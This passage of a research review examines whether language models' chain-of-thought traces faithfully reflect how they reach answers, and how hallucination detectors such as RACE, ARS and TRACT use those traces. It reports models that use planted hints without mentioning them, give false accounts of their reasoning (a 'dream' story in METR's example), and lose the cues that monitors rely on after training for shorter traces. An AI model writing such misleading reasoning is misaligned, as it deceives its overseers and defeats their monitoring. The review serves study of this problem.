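The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The keyword search accepts any trace that mentions a professor, while Claude judged whether the trace relied on the hint. A model could mention the professor's opinion, dismiss it and still follow it.

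DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The absolute rates are therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test, but both studies found many traces that left out the hint.

An unsure model may also switch to the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

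Researchers may have fewer cases to score with newer models. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. The post disputes Anthropic's conclusion that these tests no longer work.

Models can also write misleading traces when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models argue for "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Reasoning models did better than others but still produced some unfaithful traces.

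A trace that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but it may still have helped to produce the answer. In the Australian example, the tag might have led the model to recall where parliament sits, and writing that down might have led it to "Canberra". *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) tested for this indirect effect and found that hints can change the answer through the trace even when the trace never mentions them.

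### Changing a step

A more direct test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took traces that had led to right answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Ignored the error | Corrected it in writing | Reached a wrong answer |
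|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between ignoring and correcting an error is unreliable. When Jia and Mu gave the judge model four sets of instructions, the share of "ignored" errors among the recovered answers ranged from 4% to 89%. The last column is much more reliable. Two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they checked.

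The model seems to depend more on its trace when the questions are harder. But Jia and Mu also used different kinds of error, changing numbers in the school problems and inserting false statements in the harder ones. They therefore also tested false statements in school mathematics, which led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers in harder arithmetic, which did so 64.5% of the time.

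Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. Their results suggest that both matter, since false statements in the harder arithmetic led to wrong answers only about 19% to 24% of the time.

They also treat any recovery as evidence that the trace didn't determine the answer. That inference seems too strong when the correction is written in the trace. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3" and recalculates is still using its trace to reach the answer.

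Editing the written steps leaves some doubt about what happened inside the model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with activation patching on the same steps. The model had to follow a chain of two to six invented facts, such as "The r of X is Y", and write down each intermediate name. The researchers either replaced a name in the text or left the text unchanged and copied in the hidden states for a different name. Because they had invented the facts, they could predict the new answer in each case.

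When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched Qwen3-4B, the model gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. Most of the written steps therefore carried information that the model later used. Editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, and they conclude that text edits overstate how much the model depends on its steps.

Part of that difference may come from the limits of patching. Even patching the original fact in the prompt, which should change everything that follows, worked only 83% of the time.

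The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the chains grew longer, with patching success falling from 68.4% for two facts to 29.7% for six. Jia and Mu found the opposite for harder questions. A task that requires a trace can still be too hard for a weak model to use the trace well.

A useful variation for studying hallucinations is to remove a fact from the model's weights instead of its text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes studies that make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, that knowledge probably didn't lead to the answer.

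### When the model needs the trace

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, and a long calculation may not fit. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result when it produces later tokens. On this view, the trace for a hard problem is part of the computation rather than a report about it.

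The evaluation group METR made the strongest experimental case for this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial to use, such as a tag containing the answer. Others took more work, such as a formula that required counting the letters in a sentence and adding 4,002.

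METR examined 21,272 traces in which the model couldn't have used the clue without writing out some reasoning. It found only three where the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. The trace counts as faithful because it contains the calculation, even though its account of where the numbers came from is false. Under the stricter rule that a trace must acknowledge the clue, models were unreliable even with complex clues.

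The relaxed definition is often good enough for finding where an error began, since someone could still locate a wrong multiplication in the dream story. From the traces alone, OpenAI's o3 identified 99.3% of the cases in which the first model had used a clue, and correctly recognized 96.2% of the traces written without one.

METR used an unusual prompt to make the models follow clues, and it acknowledges that the prompt could also have made them mention clues more often. Its experiments also concern information in the prompt. A model may not need written reasoning to answer from a false belief it learned in training, so the trace need not show that belief.

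Even if a model needs to write a trace, it may not use the trace's content. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that models do better on some tasks when they write meaningless tokens such as dots, perhaps because each token allows more computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

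### Reasoning can hide the warning signs

If the trace helps produce the answer, it also changes the signals that hallucination detectors use. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with answers written after step-by-step reasoning.

On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's version of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 54.6% to 77.4%, but the AUROC of its token probabilities as a hallucination detector fell from 0.72 to 0.64. The model had become more confident, including in its wrong answers.

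The reason is fairly simple. For a question Q, an answer A and possible traces R,

P(A | Q) = sum over all traces of P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a trace that leads to B or one that leads to C. The probability of B is 0.5 before the model writes anything and close to 1 after it writes the trace that leads to B. A detector that measures uncertainty only at the final token therefore misses the uncertainty about which trace the model would write.

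Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors with four models, three ways of prompting for reasoning, and sets of questions and summaries. AUROC fell with reasoning prompts in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. This is a fairly weak tendency, since about half would fall if reasoning made no systematic difference. The effect varied among detectors. A method that asks a model to check sampled answers against each other got worse in 68 of its 96 comparisons, while one based on attention got worse in 41.

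The falls may also occur because reasoning corrects many errors and leaves those that were always hardest to detect. Showing that the trace hides an error requires comparing the same error with and without reasoning. Cheng and colleagues give one such case, a question about Walter Matthau's first film. The model was wrong both times, but its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0 after it wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia.

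Sampling several answers still helped a little in this case. The right film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another.

### One answer, conflicting traces

If some of the uncertainty lies in the trace, a detector could measure the trace and the answer together. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, base their detector, RACE, on the joint entropy of the two:

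H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R; A | Q)

H(R | Q) measures how much the traces vary for a given question, and H(A | Q) measures how much the answers vary. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer. Subtracting it avoids counting the shared uncertainty twice.

Suppose we ask the model where a company's founder was born. In half the samples it writes that the founder was Anna Reed, and in the other half, Paul Stone. The table gives the entropies for three invented cases.

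| Sampled responses | Entropy of traces | Entropy of answers | Mutual information | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Reed, always New York City | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reed or Stone, always New York City | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reed with New York City, Stone with Boston | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Unlike a detector that compares only the answers, the joint entropy can distinguish the first two cases. Wang and colleagues found a real example in a small DeepSeek model, which gave "New York City" in three of four responses but reached it through different and often inaccurate claims.

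RACE doesn't calculate the joint entropy directly. A small language model first reduces each trace to its essential steps, and RACE then adds up four scores:

- how much the steps of the main trace contradict the other traces
- how much the answers vary in meaning
- how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers
- what share of the names in the full trace are missing from the shortened one

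The fourth has no counterpart in the formula. Wang and colleagues include it because a trace full of abandoned ideas may be a sign of guessing.

They report that RACE had the best overall results among the detectors they compared. However, the small language model, rather than the model that wrote the answer, calculates how well the trace predicts the answers. RACE can therefore measure whether a trace supports an answer, but not whether it produced the answer. Agreement among traces, like low semantic entropy, also doesn't prove that an answer is true.

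### Removing differences in wording

Traces can also differ in style, with one using short equations and another long sentences, and a probe trained on their hidden states may learn this irrelevant difference. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, found that including the trace sometimes made a probe worse at detecting wrong answers.

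Their method, ARS, has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state at the last token of the trace, just before the answer begins.
2. Add a small amount of random noise and let the model write an answer. Repeat this several times.
3. Sort the new answers by whether they agree with the original one.
4. Train a small network to transform the hidden states of the answers, so that states for agreeing answers end up close together and states for disagreeing ones end up far apart.

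An ordinary probe then uses the transformed states. The trace stays the same throughout, so differences in its wording can't explain why one answer agrees and another doesn't. The first three steps in effect measure stability:

stability = P(the answer stays the same | small random noise)

If 9 of 10 noisy runs still give "Canberra", the stability is about 0.9. Zhang and colleagues expect hallucinated answers to be less stable. On TruthfulQA, ARS reached a detection score of 86.64%, which they report as a 19.79% improvement over the untransformed states. Training the transformation doesn't require anyone to label answers as true or false.

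ARS can work only as well as stability predicts truth, and Zhang and colleagues include a term for this in their mathematical bound. Popular misconceptions and strong false associations could be very stable. ARS also adds its noise after the model has finished the trace, so it tests how stable the answer is at that point and can't show which earlier step led to it.

### Do detectors use the reasoning at all?

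A detector may process a whole trace and still depend mostly on the last line. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, test for this by changing the text in two ways. The earlier trace, which ended with "The answer is 366" when the right answer was 284, can illustrate both changes.

- FORCE changes the last line to "The answer is 284" and leaves the faulty steps alone.
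- REMOVE deletes the last line.

In both cases the response keeps its original label, "wrong". A detector that responds to the reasoning should still distinguish these traces from sound ones. Under FORCE, every response gives the same answer, so a detector that only compares final answers has to score 0.5.

Zollicoffer and colleagues applied the changes to responses from five models on four sets of problems. They also built their own detector, TRACT, which uses simple text features such as question marks, hedging words, step length and vocabulary shared across traces. The table gives the AUROC of RACE and TRACT for Gemma-3-27B.

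| Problems | RACE, FORCE | RACE, REMOVE | TRACT, FORCE | TRACT, REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Causal reasoning | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

RACE's scores depend heavily on how the last line is treated. On the science questions under FORCE, it mostly rated the faulty traces as safer than the sound ones. When Zollicoffer and colleagues revealed the science traces one step at a time, RACE responded most strongly when the final answer appeared.

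However, FORCE is a somewhat unfair test of RACE. A trace that reaches 366 but then gives 284 as the answer no longer supports that answer, and a detector that checks for such support should react.

TRACT's steadiness is also less impressive than it looks, because the method discards the announced answer before calculating anything. It may still use the answer from the line before, such as "They add up to 366", since one of its features compares the words in the last remaining step. For Amazon's Nova Pro, TRACT scored 0.45 on the object-tracking problems, slightly worse than guessing.

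The older detectors often depend on the final answer. TRACT, which depends on it least, uses the surface form of the reasoning. It can detect hedging and wandering in a trace, but it doesn't check whether any step is correct. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their two tests as necessary but not sufficient.

### Hidden and summarized traces

All these methods need a trace, and companies don't always provide one. In their survey of the reasoning lifecycle, Yu and colleagues compare what an outsider can learn from a full trace, a summary and an answer alone. In their example, a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It answered 27, but the right answer is 3.

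| What the outsider can see | Is the answer wrong? | Does it match the visible reasoning? | Where did the error begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Yes | Yes | At step 3, which gives 29 as the remainder of 1024 instead of 1 |
| Summary that mentions the method and the result | Yes | Yes, as far as the summary goes | Unknown |
| Answer only | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

If the trace is hidden, outsiders can still catch this error by doing the calculation, but they can't find the step to correct. Yu and colleagues stress that "unknown" should not count as "no error found". This matters most for summaries, because a tidy summary can leave out the faulty step.

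By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's study mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompts asked the models to select one option, so the final answers may have left out the hint because they were short.

Training can also make a full trace less informative. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that training models to write shorter traces can remove the cues that monitors rely on, with little loss of accuracy.

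Without a trace, outsiders can still change the prompt, as McKenna and colleagues did, and establish that something in it influenced the answer. But to find out whether a particular reasoning step mattered, they would have to alter that step and have the model continue from it, which requires access to the trace.
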